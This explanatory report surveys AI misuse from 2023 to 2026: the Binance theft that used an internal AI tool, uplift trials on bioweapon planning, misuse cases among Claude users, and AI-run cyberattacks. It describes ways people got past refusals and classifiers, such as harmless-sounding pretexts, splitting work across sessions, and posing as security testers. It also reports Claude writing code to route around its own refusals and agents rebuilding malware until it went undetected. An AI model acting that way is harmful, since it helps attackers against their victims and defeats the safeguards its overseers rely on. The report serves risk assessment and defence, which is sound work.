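An attacker who takes over an employee's computer may also be able to use the employee's AI tools. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of its internal AI tools in the process. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it.

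The attack had begun in June. An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, was trying to install an AI coding tool and downloaded another program that the hackers had altered. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected passwords and keys. But the hackers had learned about the engineer's job and colleagues.

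In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a seemingly genuine interview process. It included a video meeting with the head of a company that didn't exist, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The engineer downloaded a coding assignment, which infected a work computer. On October 20, the hackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines, one of which had permission to run new software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used that machine to start the theft.

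They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out in four minutes, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and said it would repay its customers in full.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI. He described the altered program, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permission as familiar methods and said, "None of it required a model." He called it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

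The published timeline supports Segal on the familiar steps. It is less clear how much the AI tool contributed. News reports of Binance's findings do not explain whether the hackers tricked it, for example by prompt injection, or gave it orders from an employee's account. In the second case, the tool may have done little more than an ordinary program for managing computers could have done with the same access. Either way, a tool available to one engineer helped the hackers take over the computers of two others, which suggests that it had too much access or that Binance did too little to check who was using it.

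In Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao concludes more broadly that AI can now search code for flaws much more thoroughly than people could, and that this puts every bank and exchange at risk. He may be right, but the theft is poor evidence for his claim because no reported step depended on AI finding a flaw in Binance's code.

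Segal's main advice has little to do with AI. People should run code from strangers on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards, and never on a work computer. Employers should also promise not to punish staff who report running something suspicious while looking for another job. Otherwise, an employee who suspects a trap can't warn the company without revealing the job search.

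## Help with weapons: tests and known cases, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack carried out with help from a chatbot. Evidence about this danger comes mostly from experiments and, more recently, from a few cases that AI companies found among their own users.

An early test was a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got a worrying amount of information. But the exercise had no comparison group, so, like the toxic-molecule experiment of 2022, it didn't measure uplift.

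### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial tests how much AI helps, usually by comparing people who have only the internet with people who also have AI. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so most of the talented people are unlikely to end up in the same group. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing which group produced it. Careful researchers also register their main measure in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking one afterwards.

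The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of uplift. Chance alone produces some difference, especially in a small trial, so researchers also give a range of effects that would fit the data reasonably well, usually a 95 percent interval. If that range includes zero, they call the result not statistically significant. Such a result doesn't show that the AI is useless, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

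### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

The first well-known trials asked people to write plans or answer questions. In January 2024, the American research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which 36 people in teams of three planned a hypothetical attack. Plans written with AI were not significantly better than those written with the internet alone. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams using one model scored slightly lower and teams using another slightly higher. The AI-assisted plans had flaws that made success extremely unlikely. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals. With only a dozen teams, the trial could also have missed a small or moderate effect.

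The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The trial used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

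Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Anthropic was also running trials in which novices planned how to obtain a biological weapon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped them somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

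The next trial, of Claude Opus 4, contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards in May 2025. Plans written with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as plans from the internet-only group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that trials like this had only about 8 to 10 participants. One or two unusually good planners could therefore have changed the average a lot.

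Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 would let a novice make a weapon, but the model's test results had improved to the point where the company could no longer confidently rule this out. The decision was sensible because the trial was too small to measure the danger well, and waiting for a better one would have meant releasing the model without the stronger precautions in the meantime. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025.

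### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest laboratory trial began the following month. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with very little lab experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no written procedures, and had to work out for themselves which materials and equipment they needed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

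All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial mainly tested how much they could help a novice.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The table compares the result with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with the predictions of outside specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

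| Share completing the core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed rates correspond to five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

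The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after the fact, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So these models probably gave novices a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

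Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### Novices at a computer

The paper by Zhang and colleagues, also published in February 2026, reported much larger uplift. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background switched between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47 with scientific and programming experience mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI.

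AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, an increase of roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The gain is large, but more than four in five answers were wrong even with AI.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert score. On most tests, however, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help, so the novices weren't getting all they could from it.

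AI showed no benefit on one set of tasks, where the internet group scored 58.2 percent and the AI group scored 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper for these tasks, so perhaps AI helps novices mainly by finding the right source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so these results aren't enough to tell whether that explanation is correct.

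In the study, 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of having had trouble getting past safeguards. That figure may be lower for people who openly ask for help with a weapon, because some of the study's questions came from ordinary science tests and gave models little reason to refuse.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

A written answer only has to be right, but laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by doing a job or watching someone else do it. A novice may not be able to tell by looking that an experiment is going wrong. This may be why participants found YouTube so helpful. Laboratory work also has many steps, and someone who does most of them correctly can still end up with nothing.

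An expert can often recognise a bad suggestion and ask again, while a novice may act on it. Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

A later analysis suggests that wrong answers mattered more than the first results indicated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one core task, which began with choosing materials, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 of 60 people chose correctly, but only 12 completed the task. This seemed to show that most of them had failed at the hands-on work.

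According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the right materials in an unsuitable way. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

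Part of the apparent lack of manual skill was therefore the result of bad advice, which better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This removes one of the main reasons to expect the old result to hold, though it doesn't prove that a new trial would find large uplift.

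### What newer models can do

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out six months later, when the tested models were already being replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new set of trials about every six months. It says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them, rather than money, and that researchers should start designing trials for experts as well as novices.

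Several trials in 2026 tested people with more training, though on written plans. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to plan a catastrophic scenario, with or without its Mythos Preview model. Those with the model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

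In June 2026, Anthropic published tests of the next model, Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and someone skilled at using language models, planned an attack with its help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least at obtaining and producing the material. Every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemical weapons trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with the internet alone, though three is a very small comparison group.

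In a harmless exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. Two of the three general teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would normally have taken an average of 72.5 working days, but the teams did it in 16 hours. Six teams are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is some evidence that a model can replace scarce expertise, at least for planning.

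Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic found it hard to determine whether Mythos 5 had crossed the first threshold and applied safeguards as if it had. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first threshold but not the second, again with some uncertainty.

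AI may also give novices access to specialist biology software, which usually takes expertise to run. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents built on seven models could choose and run such software. The agents were good at naming the right program for a given function but worse at choosing one for a realistic project. They could operate the two programs in the study, though not reliably, and many of their failures came from mishandling data. Closed models often refused the riskier tasks.

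### Scientists among Claude's users

Experiments that measure ability can't show who is trying to use it. In July 2026, Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report on real ChatGPT conversations about biological weapons. Experts who read the conversations considered some of the answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police, and American law did not require it to.

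Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, whereas nearly all the trials had studied novices or volunteers. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began using other companies' models for requests that Claude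 would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on a virus that could cause a pandemic if it adapted to people. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked such work, so the researcher used older, weaker models, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of another reseller had the much stronger Opus 5 write a complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. This took about an hour. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

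The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a collection of natural toxins and a program to generate improved versions, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. Claude's classifiers barely interfered with either project because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

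Anthropic could see the conversations that reached its systems and some account details, but it could not see what happened in the laboratories or reliably tell what the scientists intended. The platform in the first case also used a service that hid much of its users' content. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that scientists doing potentially dangerous work want these models enough to evade restrictions, but, as Anthropic says, they are not evidence that anyone was close to using a biological weapon.

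### Rockets, drones and targeting software

The same report describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, one with a target range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software, assigning programming to one copy of the model, research to another and code checking to a third.

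Claude refused many of the group's requests, but the group hid the purpose of its work and split the work across sessions. The group eventually fired a guided rocket in a field test. Within hours it was asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon. However, the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so banning the group's accounts could not undo all the help it had received.

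In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team developed software for a swarm of attack drones. The design let an onboard model choose targets, including people, and order an explosion without human approval. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A Chinese researcher used Claude to build software that ranked an enemy's air defences as targets, and partway through changed the standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user in China produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a torpedo-interception system and improved it by having Claude play a hostile reviewer.

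The remaining two users did not develop weapons. One, in Russia, used Claude to find intermediaries who could supply restricted European goods, and stated in briefings to a superior that the aim was to get around trade controls. The other, in China, used Claude to compile intelligence briefings on foreign microwave weapons. Many of their requests looked like routine office work when viewed individually.

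The developers in these cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude mainly saved them labour, much as it does for legitimate engineers. A trial with novices can't measure that kind of uplift, and Anthropic doesn't know how far the same groups would have got with their own programmers or another company's model.

WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. Anthropic had an interest in appearing watchful, and outsiders can't check cases that have no names attached. But Anthropic also disclosed that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude helped write the code for avoiding its own refusals, details it would probably have left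 out of an advertisement.

### Does lack of skill still protect us?

Many scientists think knowledge was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly pathogen is "not as simple" as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Someone also has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to correct it, which textbooks alone can't teach. On this view, a novice would still lack the necessary practice, equipment and materials even if a chatbot explained every step.

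SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers in safety tests alarmed specialists. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable harm in the real world, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Relman's experience is a reason to doubt that an answer is safe because the information is public, since a novice with a search engine has to know what to look for. Other scientists worried that tighter limits on biology would slow medical research.

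Scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security specialists rely too heavily on attackers not having them (Jia, Bostock and Mak, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, 2026). The laboratory trial gives this some support, because more than half of the novices managed to grow cells even without AI, although this was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher.

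The evidence that AI weakens the barrier is stronger for knowledge than for practical work. Models now answer many questions that once required an expert, and better advice might have let more of the trial's novices succeed. But fewer than 7 percent in either group completed the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory that an attacker would have to find or build. The researchers also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. Nobody has shown that AI can help a novice find or build a laboratory and complete a full project there, and the one large laboratory trial is too old to rule this out for current models.

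A state weapons programme already has trained staff and laboratories, so a shortage of practical skill offers much less protection against it. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The relevant measure for these states is how much sooner they would succeed with AI, so trials with experts matter as much as trials with novices.

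## AI in cyberattacks, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, attackers went from asking AI for advice to having it carry out much of a break-in. A model that can write and run code faces fewer practical obstacles in hacking than in biology, because an entire break-in can happen on computers, while making a biological weapon requires delicate laboratory work.

### The stages of a break-in

Security specialists divide a break-in into stages. Their lists vary in length, but five stages are enough to follow the cases:

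1. Research. The attackers choose targets and look for weak points, such as a forgotten website or an employee who might answer a fake email.
2. Entry. They get in, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw that the owner hasn't repaired.
3. Spread. The first computer rarely contains what they want, so they look for more powerful accounts and move to other machines.
4. Theft. They find the valuable data and copy it.
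5. Use. They sell the data, demand a ransom or pass it to a government.

Before and during these stages, attackers also write deceptive messages and malicious software (malware), including exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular flaw.

When AI only gives advice, the attacker has to read each answer and act on it, which limits how many victims one person can handle. An AI agent can carry out the steps itself, so one person can run several break-ins at once.

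### AI as an adviser, 2023 to mid-2025

Attackers' early uses of generative AI were modest. In June 2024, Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division said AI could take a beginner to an intermediate level and make the best hackers more efficient, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024). Attackers used it to write simple scripts, find mistakes in their code and improve their phishing emails. AI helped them prepare, do research and deceive people, but they operated on victims' systems themselves.

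Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) also describes attackers in 2024 using AI as a kind of technical support. By 2025, they were asking for advice on every stage of an attack. One group linked to China consulted Google's model Gemini about cloud systems the group didn't know well. Some users whom Gemini had refused asked again, gave a harmless-sounding reason, and got an answer.

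Asking an AI model for advice can also expose an attacker. An Iranian state group asked Google's AI model for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. This gave Google a direct view of the operation and helped the company disrupt it. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have revealed these details to Google by asking for help.

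In June 2025, Google saw malware query a language model during a real operation for the first time. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using the malware against Ukraine. The malware prompted an open-weight model to write commands for collecting documents and system information, then ran whatever the model returned. AI was now being used in the theft stage, though only to write short commands for a task that people had already chosen.

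### AI carries out the attack, 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code at all five stages of an extortion campaign. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

Claude Code scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped the criminal get into networks and find more passwords, and wrote malware. It then sorted the stolen records and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin to keep the data private. The criminal had told Claude Code, in a file of standing instructions, that the work was authorised security testing.

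Claude Code made some decisions that attackers had previously made themselves, such as how to get into a particular network, but the criminal supplied the preferred methods and the priorities for choosing victims. The case is good evidence that one person can use AI to attack many organisations at once. Anthropic didn't say whether any victims paid, so the case doesn't show whether the scheme made money.

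In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a more automated campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and breached a few. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

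The group built software that split the operation into small technical tasks and assigned them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers posed as employees of security companies testing a client's defences. Claude did most of the work, from research to theft. People decided when to move from research to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to spread further, and what data to take.

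Anthropic estimated from the number and timing of Claude's requests that it did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure measures the amount of activity and doesn't account for how important each task was. If an agent spends a day examining a network and a person then takes ten minutes to decide whether to enter it, the agent has done nearly all the work, but the person has made the most important decision.

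Claude also sometimes invented passwords or mistook public information for secret data, according to Fox News' *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*. The attackers would have had to check Claude's results, which takes time and some skill.

Some outside specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that defenders could compare with their own records. The lack of technical traces is the more serious complaint. Tentler's doubt is much weaker now that other investigators have found agents doing similar work in 2026.

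But GTG-1002 was probably unusual for its time. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025, attackers mostly used AI to become more productive at research, deception and writing malware.

### The 832 banned accounts

A single striking case can't show how most attackers use AI. In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each user's actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, so the sample is a non-random subset of the accounts Anthropic banned.

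| What users sought Claude's help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other means of attack | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack or collecting data. Very few used Claude to help them spread through a network, the stage where an attacker has to keep adapting to an unfamiliar system.

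Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply the parts instead. If a user has built working malware but Anthropic knows of no victim, multiplying by an impact of zero would give a risk of zero, while adding still produces a warning. The disadvantage is that the score only measures how concerning Anthropic considers the case and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

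The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to about 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. Better models may also have contributed, because the score counts the model's help, so the same user could score higher by getting better answers.

Requests for help shifted from building attack tools toward finding accounts inside a victim's network. This supports the view that attackers were giving AI more of the break-in itself. The sample leaves out too many accounts to show how quickly the total number of such attackers grew.

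A user's technical skill was only weakly related to risk. Its correlation with the other parts of the risk score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 percent of the variation in those parts. The number of techniques a person used was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them in using software that let Claude carry out one step after another.

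Skill may still matter. The skill ratings are estimates, and the sample includes only users whose activity Anthropic noticed, so it may be missing skilled attackers who hid their purpose well. Some other findings partly reflect the scoring method. For example, users who had Claude help them move through a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all users, but the method gives such activities extra weight.

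### What a company can see of its attackers

Anthropic can read what an attacker types to Claude, but it often can't tell what happened on the victim's computers, and it can't see attackers who use only other models. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Such reports can also serve as advertising for a powerful model.

Investigators who start from the victim's systems can find stolen data and traces of an intrusion whichever model the attacker used, but they often can't tell how much of the work AI did. They may have commercial interests too, since Google and Microsoft sell both AI and security services. An account is most convincing when evidence from an AI company fits evidence from victims, which happened more often in 2026.

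### Faster campaigns in 2026

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first case in which Google believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular program for managing computers. Google's warning to the program's maker may have prevented the attack.

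Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both find and exploit the flaw, but the evidence was indirect. The exploit's code contained a lot of textbook-style explanation and an invented severity rating, both typical of a language model. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

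The type of flaw somewhat supports Google's view. The program's developer had written in an exception to the second check, so the software was running as written. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe data handling, so they would probably have missed this flaw. A language model can compare what a programmer seems to have intended with what the code allows.

Other attackers used AI for speed. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) covers a second-quarter attack that Google described in September. After breaking into one organisation's cloud system, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and launch a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. AI agents searched for weak systems and fixed problems without help, and they stole thousands of credentials belonging to other parties. SecurityWeek's *AI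 Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group already known for tampering with software that programmers download.

In this attack, AI handled research, entry and theft, but only after the attacker had got into the first system and set the goal.

The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's September report, GTG-20006, used AI even more widely. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers associated with the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole the complete development kit for one drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

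AI helped the group research targets, set up and send phishing emails, run commands on victims' systems, move through networks and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

Recognising known malware has taken defenders fairly little effort, while an attacker normally has to spend time replacing a program that defenders have learned to spot. If agents can replace it within hours, this defence becomes much less useful, although defenders can still watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying thousands of emails. Anthropic says only that attackers can now outpace traditional detection "at least in theory".

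This case has some outside support. The group also attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi systems, a method Microsoft had reported on in July, two months before Anthropic's report.

Criminals did similar things with less planning. Anthropic found several people it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same person collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let someone use an account without the password. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

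Some of these criminals also stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI services. One used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that stolen AI access has cost some companies more than $100,000 in a day. Stolen keys also make account bans less effective, because the attacker looks like a legitimate customer to the developer and can switch to another stolen key.

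In September, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack chain against real targets. In November, it reported finding one on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. When the maker of a popular web program announced a fix, AI agents compared the old and new versions, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. The server also contained data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

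Google described this as the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. The claim covers finding flaws and using them to get in, but not the rest of a break-in. A person had built the system and chosen what it should look for, and a note in the operator's files described it as a pilot. But the system decided when to start breaking in, a decision people had kept in the GTG-1002 campaign.

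### A security-testing program spreads

By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build such software themselves. Companies often pay specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses to repair, a practice called penetration testing. In July 2026, a developer published a free program that uses AI agents for this work. It contains no model of its own but can connect to many. Criminals and spies were using it by August, according to an FBI warning covered in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026).

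The developer, who had intended the program for authorised tests, withdrew it in October. By then others had copied and altered it, and, as with open-weight models, withdrawing the original did not remove the copies. In November researchers found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet, some of which may have belonged to legitimate testers.

The FBI said that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to controlling a powerful account in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole the personal data of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike thought the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China who had combined a Chinese-made program with Claude Code. It had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, based on that program and instructions written in Chinese.

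In the October attack on customers of ConnectWise, an American company that supplies software for managing computers, a group Microsoft links to China used the same program to try passwords on 327 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Such speed allowed more than 151,000 attempts, but all of them failed because the systems locked nearly all of them out.

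The group had more success with credentials stolen from ConnectWise's own applications, which many customers' systems already trusted. It tried to sign in at more than 2,250 customer organisations. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity at almost 1,000 and successful sign-ins at more than 300. It isn't clear how many of these the attackers exploited, or how they had stolen the credentials. AI helped them use the credentials on many customers before anyone could react, but there is no evidence that they used AI to steal them.

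The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on October 22 and took several applications offline as a precaution. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, later called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). At that point the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole, and Regnier wouldn't say who was responsible.

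On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, also reports the agency's view that the AI tools give a typical attacker no new capability. They search faster and more thoroughly and cost little, but they make so much noise that defenders can spot them fairly easily. Both the NCSC and Google expect this advantage for defenders to shrink.

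According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review also concluded that no use of AI it had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. This finding is important because the agency helps victims and doesn't sell a model. But old methods can do much more damage when they take less effort. A forgotten password on an obscure server was a small risk when a person had to find it, but the risk is larger when agents can check every server an organisation has.

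The agency gave no number for the rise. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These totals don't separate attacks that used AI from others, and they end just before the rise began.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The attackers in Anthropic's cases used models that anyone could sign up for. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Guru and colleagues write that the model is close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and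 exploiting flaws.

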